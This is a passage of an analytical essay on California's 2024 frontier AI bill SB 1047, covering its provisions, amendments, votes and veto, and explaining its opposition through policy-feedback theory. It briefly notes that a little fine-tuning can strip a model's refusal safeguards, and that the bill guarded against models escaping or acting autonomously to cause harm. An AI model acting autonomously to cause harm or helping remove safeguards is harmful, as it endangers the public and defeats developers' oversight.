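# How California's SB 1047 Created Its Own Opposition: Self-Undermining Policy Feedback and a Frontier AI Safety Bill

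## What was SB 1047, and what happened to it?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill. It would have required developers of the largest AI models to assess them for catastrophic dangers, write and follow a plan for managing those dangers, and keep the ability to switch the models off. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it on 7 February. The Senate passed it on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly, the legislature's lower house, passed an amended version on 28 August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

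Almost no legislator had voted against SB 1047 when it passed the Senate, but in the four months between that vote and the veto, it became the subject of a national fight. Money and an ideological dispute about AI risk explain some of that fight. The bill's design may explain some of it too, but judging how much requires knowing what the bill required and whom it applied to.

### Models, compute, weights and fine-tuning

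A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, and one of the most expensive to train. A model at the frontier one year may be ordinary two years later. A legislature that wants to regulate frontier models therefore needs a test to distinguish them from other models, ideally one that developers can apply before building anything.

The usual test is training compute. Modern AI models consist of weights, numerical parameters (often hundreds of billions of them) that determine how the model turns an input into an output. During training, computers repeatedly adjust the weights while processing an enormous body of data. Each arithmetic operation in this process is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of these operations. Developers can estimate the total in advance, and models trained with more compute have generally been more capable.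 But two models trained with the same compute can differ considerably in capability, and developers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation.

Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can download these open-weight models, run them on their own hardware and change them. Meta's Llama family was the best-known American example in 2024. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, which lets them watch how customers use a model, block a customer or withdraw the model altogether. Developers that have released their weights can't do any of this to the copies on other people's machines.

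Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data to change or specialise its behaviour. For instance, a software firm might fine-tune a general model on medical records. This usually takes a tiny fraction of the original compute, so companies and university groups that could never afford to train a frontier model can adapt one. The result is a derivative model, a term SB 1047 defined broadly to include exact copies, modified copies and combinations of a model with other software.

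### The author, the sponsors and the case for a state law

In Sacramento, the legislator who carries a bill is called its author, and the outside organisations that bring it forward are called its sponsors. SB 1047 had three sponsors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit that researches catastrophic risks from AI. Economic Security California is an advocacy group that works mainly on household incomes and corporate power. Encode, then called Encode Justice, is a youth movement that Sneha Revanur started in 2020 while growing up in San José. Three other Democratic senators, Richard Roth, Susan Rubio and Henry Stern, signed on as coauthors.

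The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the staff analysis for the bill's first hearing, describes its purpose as making developers of powerful models, and the companies that supply their computing power, adopt safeguards against critical harms. At an Assembly hearing on 18 June, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), Wiener explained why California should act on an issue that isn't specific to the state. He argued that Congress was "fairly paralyzed" on technology and, apart from the law against TikTok, had passed nothing significant in the field since the 1990s. The federal executive had done more, and Wiener said that SB 1047 drew heavily on President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which had already used 10^26 operations as a threshold for reporting to the government.

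He also pointed out that the large developers had promised, most recently at a summit in Seoul a few weeks earlier, to run much the same evaluations that the bill would require. He objected to relying on these promises because nobody could know who would be running the companies in five years or how much pressure for profit they would be under. Ari Kagan, who testified for Economic Security California Action, also argued that voluntary commitments put companies that keep them at a disadvantage against competitors that don't.

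Assembly Member Jacqui Irwin asked Wiener what the harm would be in waiting. He cited data privacy and social media, where he said legislators had waited until the damage was done. The comparison is limited because those harms came from products that millions of people were already using, whereas SB 1047 concerned models that, as Wiener told the same hearing, did not exist yet as far as anyone knew. He was arguing against the habit of waiting, and his examples could not show that this particular danger was real. Much of the later dispute was about whether it was.

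### The text the Senate passed in May

Legislators amended SB 1047 ten times, five times in each house, so any account of its contents needs to give the date of the version it describes. The Senate voted on the 16 May text. Readers can recover that wording from the 5 June edition of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which prints the new words beside the ones they replaced.

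The duties applied to developers of a covered model, and a model could qualify in either of two ways. The first was training compute of more than 10^26 operations. The second was enough training compute that one could reasonably expect the model to perform as well, on the benchmarks commonly used for leading models, as a model trained on more than 10^26 operations in 2024. Under this second condition, the bill would still apply if better training methods let developers match that performance with a tenth of the compute. Neither condition set a minimum cost. The floor of $100 million in computing costs, which Wiener stressed at the June hearing as proof that the bill left start-ups alone, entered the text on 5 June, two weeks after the Senate vote.

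What the developer had to guard against was critical harm, the bill's term for four kinds of catastrophe:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that causes mass casualties;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that do at least $500 million of damage, in one incident or several related ones;
- at least $500 million of damage by an AI model that acts on its own in ways that would break the criminal law if a human did the same;
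- other grave threats to public safety and security of comparable severity.

A model had a "hazardous capability" if someone could use it to cause one of these harms and the harm would have been significantly harder to cause without a covered model. The capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned or otherwise modified the model to bring it out, so developers had to consider possible modifications as well as the original model.

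Before training began, the developer had to either determine that the planned model qualified for a "limited duty exemption" or take on the full set of duties. The May text allowed the exemption if the developer could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, after allowing for a margin of safety and for later modifications. One way to qualify was to show that the model would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks, and have no greater general ability, than a model that was already exempt or a smaller one that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities. A developer claiming the exemption then had to file a certificate with the state, under penalty of perjury, giving its grounds. A developer that made an honest mistake could stay within the law by reporting the error within 30 days of finishing training and taking the model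 out of operation until it met the full duties.

Wiener's original bill called the judgement behind this exemption a "positive safety determination", and required every developer of a covered model to find out before training whether it could make one. An amendment on 16 April changed the name. In May, an industry coalition objected in a letter to the Senate Appropriations Committee, published by the Software & Information Industry Association, or SIIA (2024), that only the terminology had changed, and that the elements of the test and the consequences of failing it were the same. Organised opposition had therefore begun before the Senate's floor vote, in which 32 senators supported the bill.

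For a model without the exemption, the developer's duties also began before training. The developer needed cybersecurity good enough, given the risks, to stop well-funded attackers from stealing the weights or tampering with them. It had to follow "covered guidance", which meant guidance from the federal standards agency NIST and a new state office, as well as industry best practices. It also had to write a safety and security protocol, on which most of the other requirements depended.

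The protocol had to give assurance either that the developer would not produce a hazardous model or enable anyone to derive one, or that its safeguards would prevent an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It had to name the tests the developer would run and the results that would be good enough, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the procedure. The tests had to allow for fine-tuning by experts trying to draw dangerous abilities out of the model. The developer also had to put senior staff in charge of carrying out the protocol, send the state a copy, review it every year and file any changed version within ten business days. The developer could not start training if there remained an unreasonable risk that somebody, or the model itself, could use its hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. Wiener described the scheme to the Assembly committee as evaluation at two points, before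 training and again before release. He was right that it required no licence, since developers would judge their own models and answer for the judgement afterwards.

SB 1047 required a developer to build in, before training a model, the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown". This meant stopping the model, all copies of it and all derivative models on every computer, including rented ones, in the custody, control or possession of "a person". The May version did not limit who that person could be. The June amendment limited the requirement to computers controlled or held by the original developer and by operators of computing clusters.

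The bill required developers to certify their compliance to the state each year, again under penalty of perjury, in a statement signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. An officer who knowingly signed a false certificate would have personally risked criminal prosecution, whereas the bill's other penalties were civil. Developers also had to report safety incidents, which covered theft or escape of the model's weights, critical failure of the controls on the model, unauthorised use of a hazardous capability, and dangerous behaviour by the model that no user had requested.

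The certificates and reports would have gone to a new Frontier Model Division inside the California Department of Technology. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Passed Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, which summarises the version of 21 May, the Division would review the annual certification reports and publish summaries of its findings, and it could charge fees. Developers of non-exempt models would have had to implement its guidance, and their protocols would have had to meet any further criteria it set. Because an office that did not yet exist would have written part of the standard, the cost of compliance was hard to estimate in May 2024.

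The bill also required companies that rented out computing power to have written procedures for finding out who a customer was and what they meant to do, whenever the customer wanted enough computing power to train a covered model. Wiener called this a "know your customer requirement" for cloud providers. The bill defined a computing cluster as a set of machines with fast connections between them and a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, a cluster of exactly that size would take about eleven and a half days to reach the 10^26-operation threshold for covered models, so the rules applied to data centres where a customer could plausibly train one. Wiener said that sellers of computing power also had to price transparently, which he presented as a help to start-ups.

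Wiener told the hearing that whistleblower protection had been in the bill from the beginning. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for that hearing, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), begins with an open letter in which current and former employees of frontier AI companies warn about the technology's risks. In the final version, a developer could not stop employees from taking information to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or punish them for it, if the employees had reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the law or that its model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

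The bill would have had the Department of Technology commission consultants to create CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster for research on the safe deployment of large models. Wiener called it "an equalizer" that would give small start-ups, researchers and community groups access to hardware they could not afford. But the bill appropriated no money, so its most concrete benefit for small developers would have depended on a future budget, while the duties on developers would have followed from the statute itself.

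The state's Attorney General could enforce the bill by suing for civil penalties. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2024), the final version capped these at 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and 30 per cent for any later one. For a model that cost $100 million in compute, the caps would be $10 million and $30 million. One of the August amendments also restricted penalties when a violation had done no harm, according to the campaign's own *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

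### From intent bill to veto

Wiener had announced his plans in September 2023 with SB 294, an intent bill, which declares what the legislature means to do without imposing duties on anyone. SB 1047 was the version that would have imposed duties. The dates and votes below come from the official action history, as copied in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*.

| Date | Event | Vote |
|---|---|---|
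| September 2023 | Wiener introduces SB 294 | |
| 7 February 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 | |
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee approves it | 9–0 |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee approves it | 11–0 |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee approves it, with amendments | 5–0 |
| 21 May | Senate passes it | 32–1 |
| 5 June | Wiener amends it in the Assembly | |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee approves it, with amendments | 8–0 |
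| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee approves it, with amendments | 9–1 |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee approves it, with amendments | 11–3 |
| 28 August | Assembly passes it | 48–16 |
| 29 August | Senate accepts the Assembly's amendments | 30–9 |
| 9 September | Legislature presents it to the governor | |
| 29 September | Governor Newsom vetoes it | |

Sources differ on the Assembly vote count. The official record, the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024), lists 48 ayes and 16 noes by name. Ghaffary (2024), reporting for Bloomberg on the day of the vote, gave the count as 41 to 9, and Senator Scott Wiener's office, in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, gave it as 49 to 15. Forty-one votes are a bare majority of the 80-seat Assembly, so Ghaffary's figure is probably the tally when the bill cleared, before other members had added their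 votes.

By late August the coalition against the bill included open-source developers, start-up founders, venture investors, some prominent academic researchers, business and technology trade associations, several Democratic members of Congress, OpenAI and Meta. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2024) quotes Meta's letter to lawmakers.

The legislature's votes moved in the same direction, but by less than the contrast between one no in the Senate in May and sixteen in the Assembly in August suggests. Within the Senate, the ayes fell only from 32 to 30 between May and August, while the noes rose from one to nine. LegiScan's *Votes* records seven senators who did not vote in May; subtracting the August votes from the 40 seats leaves only one. The totals don't show which senators changed position, but they suggest that the new noes came more from senators who had not voted in May than from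 former supporters.

In California, not voting is often a polite way to oppose a bill. The June hearing offers a small test of this, because the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2024) lists the votes by name. Three of the eleven members, Joe Patterson, Diane Dixon and Josh Hoover, did not vote on SB 1047 in committee, and all three voted against it on the floor in August. Of the eight who supported it in committee, only Irwin, who had asked about the harm in waiting, later voted against it. Even on the floor, at least thirteen members did not vote on SB 1047 but did vote on the next bill listed in the Journal for 28 August, on which the Assembly voted 77 to 0.

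Some of the opposition that became visible over the summer, then, probably already existed in May, either unspoken or expressed in lobbying letters. Using the 32–1 vote as a baseline therefore overstates how much opposition arose afterwards. But roll calls don't record the views of engineers, investors and professors outside the Capitol, and opposition among them did grow.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, objecting mainly that it singled out models by their size and cost and ignored where people used them. The Legislature did not override the veto by the 30 November deadline.

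## What makes a reform create its own opponents, and can a bill do so before it becomes law?

Laws are the result of politics, but they also affect the politics that follows. Research on policy feedback studies how an existing policy can change who organises, what they want and what resources they have. E. E. Schattschneider, an American political scientist who studied tariffs, wrote in 1935 that "new policies create a new politics". In 1993 Paul Pierson gave the idea its modern form by distinguishing two ways this happens. Policies give people resources and incentives, such as a pension worth defending or a tax worth fighting. People also learn from policies what the government intends and how it regards them.

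Social Security, the federal pension programme that Congress created in 1935, is the standard example of a policy that built its own support. Full benefits took years to arrive, so few recipients could defend it at first, and *Policy Feedback and the Politics of the Affordable Care Act* (Béland, Rocco and Waddan, 2019) quotes a description of the young programme as a "frail political entity". The payments later raised older people's incomes, gave them more time for politics by allowing them to retire, and created a shared interest that parties and lobby groups could appeal to. AARP, the main lobby group for older Americans, grew alongside the programme. Workers had paid in through payroll taxes and felt that they had earned their pensions, as President Franklin Roosevelt had expected. Conservative politicians who later wanted to cut the programme found it very difficult.

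This is self-reinforcing feedback, and for years most feedback research was about such cases. In self-undermining feedback, a policy weakens its own support or strengthens its opponents. In a 2015 article, Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver set out three ways this can happen, and Béland and colleagues apply them to the Affordable Care Act (ACA), President Obama's 2010 health insurance law.

### How policies lose support

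Jacobs and Weaver start with organised interests that suffer losses they did not anticipate. A group supports a policy, or at least tolerates it, because it expects to benefit or to lose little. If its losses turn out to be larger than expected, perhaps because the economy or the population has changed, the group turns against the policy. It can act quickly because it already has staff, members and money. Béland and colleagues give the example of employers that backed pension programmes but came to oppose them as the population aged and costs rose.

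European biofuels policy lost part of its coalition in a similar way. Farmers, biofuel producers and environmental groups supported the European Union's promotion of fuel made from crops, which the environmental groups expected to reduce carbon emissions. But when farmers use existing cropland to grow fuel, other farmers may clear forests or grassland to replace the lost food. *Biofuels*, a report from the European campaign group Transport & Environment, explains that this "indirect land use change" can release very large amounts of carbon.

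The 2009 EU law did not account for the effect, although it required the European Commission to report on it by 2010. According to the same group's *Seven years’ biofuels deliberations teaches us ‘put quality before quantity’*, the resulting research found that many biofuels were bad for the climate, especially biodiesel, which made up 70 per cent of EU consumption. In October 2012 the Commission proposed capping food-based biofuels at 5 per cent of transport energy by 2020. The member states and the European Parliament took another two and a half years to agree. Transport & Environment had campaigned for the change and is not a neutral source, but the sequence fits the mechanism well, because supporters of a policy discovered that it did harm and began to work against it.

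Farmers and producers still had good reasons to defend biofuels, and the EU reduced its support but did not end it. Skogstad (2017), in *Policy Feedback and Self-Reinforcing and Self-Undermining Processes in EU Biofuels Policy*, follows the policy from the late 1990s to 2015 and finds both kinds of feedback. She traces them partly to EU institutions, which required agreement among several bodies and provided regular opportunities to review the policy.

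Voters can turn against a policy as well. People tend to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, so politicians who want to end a policy have reason to present it as taking something away. Jacobs and Weaver argue that this framing is easier when the losses fall on particular people or within a short period, because ordinary citizens can see such losses.

The number of people who lose can be small. The ACA's individual mandate required most Americans to have health insurance or pay a penalty. *Unraveling from Within?* (Oberlander and Weaver 2015) cites forecasts that 30 million people would be uninsured in 2016, but that about 24 million of them would be exempt from the penalty and only 4 million people would be subject to it. The mandate was still one of the best-known parts of the law, and it was consistently unpopular. In a January 2017 poll that Béland and colleagues cite,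 27 per cent of Americans said the ACA had helped them and 26 per cent said it had harmed them.

Jacobs and Weaver's remaining mechanism is a widening menu of alternatives. When a policy works badly, politicians, officials and experts look for replacements, and each credible one makes the existing policy less secure. Their example was American health care before the ACA. Rising costs had made large employers unhappy with the system, reformers could point to its failings, and experts had developed other models. Even then, reform had to wait until the Democrats won the presidency and large majorities in Congress in 2008. A lack of alternatives later helped protect the ACA. In 2017 Republicans controlled Congress and the White House but could not agree on a replacement that would avoid taking insurance away from 20 million or more people.

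Opponents of a bill have an easier job because they don't need to agree on an alternative. Defeating the bill leaves existing law in place, so a coalition whose members want quite different things can hold together until the vote.

The ACA also shows how hard it is to separate feedback from other influences on opinion. No Republican in either house voted for the final law, and the party's opposition began before anyone had received a benefit or paid a penalty. In May 2010, 72 per cent of Democrats viewed the law favourably and 85 per cent of Republicans viewed it unfavourably. By October 2016, after more than six years of experience with the law, those figures had barely changed, at 76 and 83 per cent. Lawrence Jacobs and Mettler argue in *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics* that feedback does not always occur, and that partisanship or distrust of government can offset it. Oberlander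 and Weaver add that self-undermining feedback is rarely enough to change a policy by itself.

Party loyalty can't explain the fight over SB 1047 in the same way, since Democrats wrote the bill and prominent Democrats opposed it. But beliefs about AI risk could have had a similar effect, because someone who thought the danger was imaginary had a reason to oppose the bill regardless of its provisions.

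### Who pays, and when they find out

The American political scientist James Q. Wilson predicted who would fight over a policy from how widely its costs and benefits are spread. When the costs fall on a few organised groups and millions of people each gain a little, the groups have a strong reason to lobby, while most of the people who gain have hardly any. Wilson called this entrepreneurial politics, because such a policy usually needs a determined politician or campaigner to act for a public that won't organise itself.

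The ACA's tax on medical devices shows the pattern. According to Oberlander and Weaver, it would have raised about $29 billion over ten years, a marginal part of the law's funding. The manufacturers lobbied aggressively for repeal and won support in both parties. The tax's small size probably made repeal more likely, since Congress could remove it without endangering the law's main benefits.

SB 1047 looks like a clear case of concentrated costs and diffuse benefits. A handful of companies would have had to comply, and everyone else would have gained a somewhat lower chance of catastrophe, which nobody can observe. Wilson's scheme predicts that the largest developers would oppose almost any version of the bill. It is much less useful for explaining why start-up founders and university researchers opposed it, since most of them would never have trained a model large enough to be covered. They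 must have expected costs that are not obvious from the thresholds, or had other motives. Pierson criticised typologies like Wilson's on related grounds, arguing that a single policy has many features, which can have different political effects depending on the parties and institutions around it.

Wilson's prediction also assumes that groups know how a policy will affect them. Leah Stokes, a political scientist at UC Santa Barbara, found that they often don't. Her 2020 book *Short Circuiting Policy* examines clean energy laws in Texas, Kansas, Arizona and Ohio, and introduces the term "fog of enactment", which a summary from her department defines as the gap between what people expect from a policy and its actual outcome. The Breakthrough Institute's review of the book, *Peering Through "The Fog of Enactment"*, explains that the fog is thicker when a policy is new, technical or divided between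 levels of government. Legislators and their staff admitted to Stokes that they often could not predict what a law would do, even in their own areas of expertise.

Stokes's main example is the renewable portfolio standard, a rule that requires electricity suppliers to get a rising share of their power from renewable sources by a given date. Several states adopted such standards before electric utilities understood what the rules would cost. The utilities learned more as the first states put them into practice, and they and conservative groups began to organise across state lines. By then the laws had created informed opponents but not enough supporters to resist them, and several states weakened or repealed their standards.

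The Breakthrough Institute reviewer doubts that learning what a policy costs sorts people into supporters and opponents as neatly as Stokes suggests. Under net metering, households with solar panels receive the full retail price for the power they send to the grid. Some conservatives and libertarians supported this alongside the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation, while utilities were often on the same side as advocates for low-income customers. Some utilities have even adopted renewable targets beyond what their states require.

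SB 1047 was new and technical, so its effects should have been hard to predict. The utilities in Stokes's cases could learn from states where the rules were already operating, but no developer had ever complied with SB 1047 or anything much like it. Its opponents had only the text, their lawyers' opinions and one another to go by. They could overestimate the costs of complying as easily as underestimate them, and a founder who wrongly believed that the bill covered small companies would fight it just as hard as one who was right. Better information brings opponents into the fight in Stokes's account, but it could keep them out when they have misread the bill.

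### Motives, means and opportunities

Eric Patashnik, a political scientist at Brown University, has combined several of these ideas in a theory of policy backlash, which he defines as widely noticed resistance to a change, or an attempted change, in existing policy. In his 2023 book *Countermobilization*, he argues that a group needs a motive, the means and an opportunity to organise against a policy. In a review of the same title, SoRelle (2025) explains how the three fit together.

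The motive comes mostly from the policy's design. People who believe a reform will shift costs onto them or take benefits away have a reason to resist it, even if they are mistaken. The loss needn't be financial. *Limiting Policy Backlash* (Patashnik 2019) argues that people also mobilise when they think a policy shows too little respect for their values or their status in society. A group with a motive also needs the means to keep a campaign going and an opportunity, meaning a place in the political system where officials are willing to listen. The American system has many such places. A group that could not stop SB 1047 in committee could try again on the floor of either house, appeal to members of Congress, and finally go to the governor.

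If Patashnik is right, a bill's wording cannot explain a backlash on its own. A badly drafted bill may pass without much trouble if the people it annoys have no money or connections, and a careful one may fail because its few opponents are rich. SB 1047's opponents included some of the wealthiest companies and investors in California, whose wealth had nothing to do with the bill. Its design could at most give them, and the less wealthy groups that also opposed it, a reason to use the resources they already had.

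Patashnik tested his theory on reforms that produced strong backlash, in areas such as health care, trade, immigration and gun control. He also studied several that did not, including the government's rescue of the savings and loan industry and the extension of welfare benefits to people with felony drug convictions. The cases without strong backlash matter because almost every policy has losers. A researcher who studied only backlashes would always find somebody with a motive to oppose the policy, but would learn little about when that motive leads to action.

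Patashnik coded 1,932 *New York Times* articles from 1960 to 2019 that used the word "backlash" in connection with a domestic issue, to trace how common backlash has been. The counts were highest in 1964 (171), 1966 (131), 2017 (102) and 2016 (98). In the 1960s the articles were largely about civil rights, but by the 2010s they covered health care, trade and immigration, among many other issues. Most described resistance by conservatives. How often one newspaper used the word is a rough guide to how often people organised, so the data are better evidence for Patashnik's main conclusion, that backlash has spread to almost every area of policy, than for any claim about its total amount.

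Patashnik also proposed eight strategies for preventing backlash against policies that serve scattered or poorly organised people. Two of them concern taxes and benefits: making a programme more progressive only once it is well established, and relying more on taxes that people don't notice. The other six apply more widely:

- assess the risk of backlash while designing the policy;
- recognise that a reform can threaten a group's identity or status;
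- balance the wishes of a party's base against those of its less committed supporters;
- weaken the institutions that support groups profiting from the existing arrangements;
- divide the interests of those groups;
- win over some of the other party's politicians.

He claimed only that these strategies would improve the odds. Patashnik and Weaver (2020), in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, add that policy analysts tend to ask whether a proposal can pass but rarely whether it will build a constituency afterwards. They offer a checklist of warning signs for analysts who want to consider both questions.

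Another common strategy is to deliver benefits early and impose costs late. The ACA did this in part. Young adults could stay on their parents' insurance soon after the law passed, whereas the tax on expensive insurance plans was not due until 2018. SB 1047 had few benefits to deliver early. Its main benefit was the absence of a disaster, which has no recipients who could form a lobby like AARP. CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster, might have given researchers and start-ups something to defend, but the bill provided no money for it. Dividing the opposition was a more realistic aim. If small developers could be confident that the duties would fall only on the very largest companies, those companies would have to oppose the bill alone. The $100 million cost floor that Wiener added in June was a sensible step in that direction.

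### Feedback from a bill that never took effect

Most research on policy feedback concerns policies that governments adopted. In the basic model, a policy changes politics, and those changes later affect the policy. SB 1047 never became law, so it gave nobody money, imposed no fines and set up no agency. If feedback requires a policy in force, the bill could not have produced any.

Patashnik's work allows for backlash against a bill that hasn't become law. His 2019 article places backlash "during or after" a policy's enactment, and his definition goes further by including reactions to attempted changes. One of his examples is the reaction against the "cap-and-trade" climate bill, which would have limited carbon emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. The US House passed the bill in 2009, but it never became law.

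SoRelle questions whether so broad a definition is useful. She points out that political scientists already expect people with concentrated costs to be active in politics, and she doubts that "backlash" is the right word for interest groups that organise to avoid losing resources under a proposed policy. She suggests keeping the word for people responding to a real or perceived loss of status. Her clearest example is the conservative campaign in North Carolina against protecting transgender people from discrimination. The campaigners believed that the change lowered their own standing, even though they would not have paid anything or lost any benefit if the protections had stood.

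SoRelle's objection is a strong one in the case of SB 1047. Companies normally lobby against bills that would impose compliance costs on them, and explaining this doesn't require a theory of feedback. But her alternative would leave out too much. The utilities Stokes studied were protecting their revenue, yet they also learned from the first laws, built new alliances and changed what later legislatures could do. It seems better to ask whether a proposal changed who took part in politics and how they behaved afterwards, regardless of what they stood to lose.

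Some evidence suggests that people react to rules before the rules take effect. *Follow the Pipeline*, a study of American federal rulemaking since 1995, covers 41,000 proposed regulations. Agencies turned only two-thirds of them into final rules, after an average of two years, but the study found substantial effects on firms while the rules were still proposals. This shows that proposals change behaviour, which is only part of what feedback requires, because a firm can adjust its business to a coming rule without campaigning against it.

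The ACA provides examples closer to politics. By 2015, labour unions were fiercely opposing its tax on expensive insurance plans, three years before the tax was due to start. The law also created the Independent Payment Advisory Board to restrain spending on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. Opponents called it a "death panel". Five years after the law passed, the board had no members and had made no decisions, but it had become a political liability for the Obama administration. Congress had already enacted these provisions, so opponents had to expect them to take effect unless someone intervened. Opponents of a bill must also judge whether it will pass. After SB 1047 passed the Senate 32–1, its opponents would have had good reason to take it seriously.

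Mettler, Jacobs and Zhu argue in *Policy Threat, Partisanship, and the Case of the Affordable Care Act* that a credible threat to a policy increases feedback by making people pay more attention to the policy and triggering their aversion to loss. A proposal to repeal a law could therefore set off a political reaction without passing. But the feedback they describe comes from the existing law, as people defend something they already have.

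The opposition to SB 1047 could instead have been self-reinforcing feedback from a period of light regulation. By 2024 developers were used to training and releasing models with few legal restrictions. Companies had built products on open-weight models, and investors had funded them. Like pensioners under Social Security, these people had something to protect. If so, almost any serious AI bill would have provoked their resistance, and the wording of SB 1047 would have mattered very little.

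If the bill's design did matter, it must have done so mainly through what people learned or believed about it. Pierson's two routes are resources and interpretation. Before a bill is enacted, people can only anticipate the resources, but they can already learn from it what legislators intend to do and whom they regard as a source of danger. They also have an incentive to organise while they can still change the outcome. The legislature revised SB 1047 repeatedly and other lawmakers later took up the same subject, so the reaction could also influence further rounds of policy. Calling this self-undermining feedback extends the term beyond its usual meaning, and three tests can help decide whether the evidence justifies doing so.

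1. Did a specific provision bring in a group that would otherwise have stayed out? Companies that would have paid under any version of the bill tell us nothing here, which deals with most of SoRelle's objection. The best evidence would be a group with no direct duties that organised after learning of a particular clause, especially if it had ignored similar proposals without that clause. A group's own explanation is weaker evidence. Someone who opposes all AI regulation still has every reason to attack a bill at its least popular point.

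2. Did changing that provision change the group's behaviour? If a group withdrew or softened its opposition after an amendment, the clause probably mattered. Continued opposition is harder to interpret. The clause may never have been the real reason, or the amendment may have fixed only part of the problem. The group may also have committed so much money and reputation to the campaign by then, and gained so many allies, that it no longer wanted to stop.

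3. Did the mobilization alter later rounds of policy? Ordinary lobbying can end with the vote, whereas feedback should have effects that last, such as organisations that survive the bill or legislators who avoid its most contentious clauses the next time. AI politics would have changed after 2024 in any case, as the companies grew richer and their models more capable. A new industry campaign therefore counts as feedback from SB 1047 only if its organisers came out of the earlier fight, or had that fight in mind when they started.

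## Why did open-source developers see the bill as a threat?

A company that publishes a model's weights gives up control over how people use the copies. It also can't reliably fix a faulty safeguard, because people share the files with others the company has never dealt with, and nobody has to install a later, safer version.

Safeguards are also easy to remove. A model refuses to help build a weapon because its developer trained it to refuse, and further training can undo that. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection illustrated how little training this could take. According to leaked figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text). OpenAI's guidance was that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about one 65-millionth of GPT-4's original training data.

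A legal duty that continues after a model's release is therefore much harder on developers who publish weights. SB 1047 imposed two such duties. The original developer was responsible for derivative models and had to be able to shut its model down.

### Responsibility for other people's versions

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as Wiener introduced it in February, put these duties on the developer of the original model and none on people who made derivatives. Before releasing a covered model that lacked the exemption for demonstrably safe models, the developer needed reasonable safeguards to stop anyone from using the model or a derivative to cause a critical harm, or from using the model to create a derivative that caused one. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model.

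The word "reasonable" limited what a court could expect of a developer, but the bill set no minimum share of a derivative model that had to be the original developer's work for that developer to be responsible for it. A second company could spend more on retraining a model than the first had spent on building it, and the first would still have had to guard against harm from the retrained model.

Wiener's June amendments set a threshold for fine-tuning at 25 per cent of a model's original training compute. Above that, whoever fine-tuned the model became responsible for it, according to the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. Two weeks later the Assembly committee replaced the percentage with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, which is 30 per cent of the minimum training compute for a covered model.

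Neither threshold helped with the case that worried open-weight developers most, in which someone strips out a model's safeguards. Doing so takes a tiny fraction of either amount, so the original developer would always have remained responsible for the result. The committee acknowledged this difficulty in its analysis. On guaranteeing a model's safety against that much fine-tuning by others, it wrote, "It is not clear that this is possible." It still supported the bill, and proposed that a state office adjust the figure from 2027 as evidence accumulated. This supports the open-source objection better than anything in the opponents' letters, because it comes from people who wanted the bill to pass.

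The final version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), kept the fixed figure but required developers to take only reasonable care, the ordinary negligence standard.

### The shutdown requirement

Until June, the shutdown requirement extended to copies and derivatives held by any "person", which could mean any individual or company. Developers who had published a model's weights could not meet it, because users could edit the software to remove any remote switch. Developers could avoid the requirement by qualifying for the exemption, so the text did not ban open weights, but to qualify they had to rule out dangerous capabilities even after other people modified the model.

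Wiener (2024) wrote in *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, dated 20 May, that developers had to be able to disable a model only while they possessed it, and "not after it is open sourced". The text that the Senate passed the next day contained no such limit and still referred to "a person", as the California Legislature's April edition had. Wiener probably intended the narrower rule, since he amended the definition two weeks later, but the open-source developers who were alarmed in May had read the text correctly.

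The California Legislature's June version of the bill limited whose computers the shutdown requirement covered. It also excluded models that users had obtained under a licence open to anyone without separate negotiation, as open-source licences typically are. The California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, complained that this was needlessly hard to interpret, and the Assembly committee rewrote it. A shutdown would now cover the training of a covered model, the covered model itself, and any derivatives that the developer controlled. Unmodified copies counted as derivatives, so developers would not have to shut down copies on strangers' machines. The committee told the open-source community to "rest easy".

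The European Audiovisual Observatory's summary of the text shows that the words about the developer's control applied to derivatives but still not to the covered model itself. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, criticised the provision in an August letter to Wiener. Wiener (2024) replied in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that the bill was "clear" that the duty ended when a model left the developer's possession. That was the most likely reading by then, but the text became clear only when the final version limited the requirement to covered models "controlled by a developer".

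| Version | Fine-tuned copies the original developer answered for | What the developer had to be able to shut down |
|---|---|---|
| February to May | All, however extensive the changes | The model and all copies and derivatives held by "a person" |
| 5 June | Those using up to 25% of the original compute | Copies held by the developer or a cluster operator, except those under a standard open licence |
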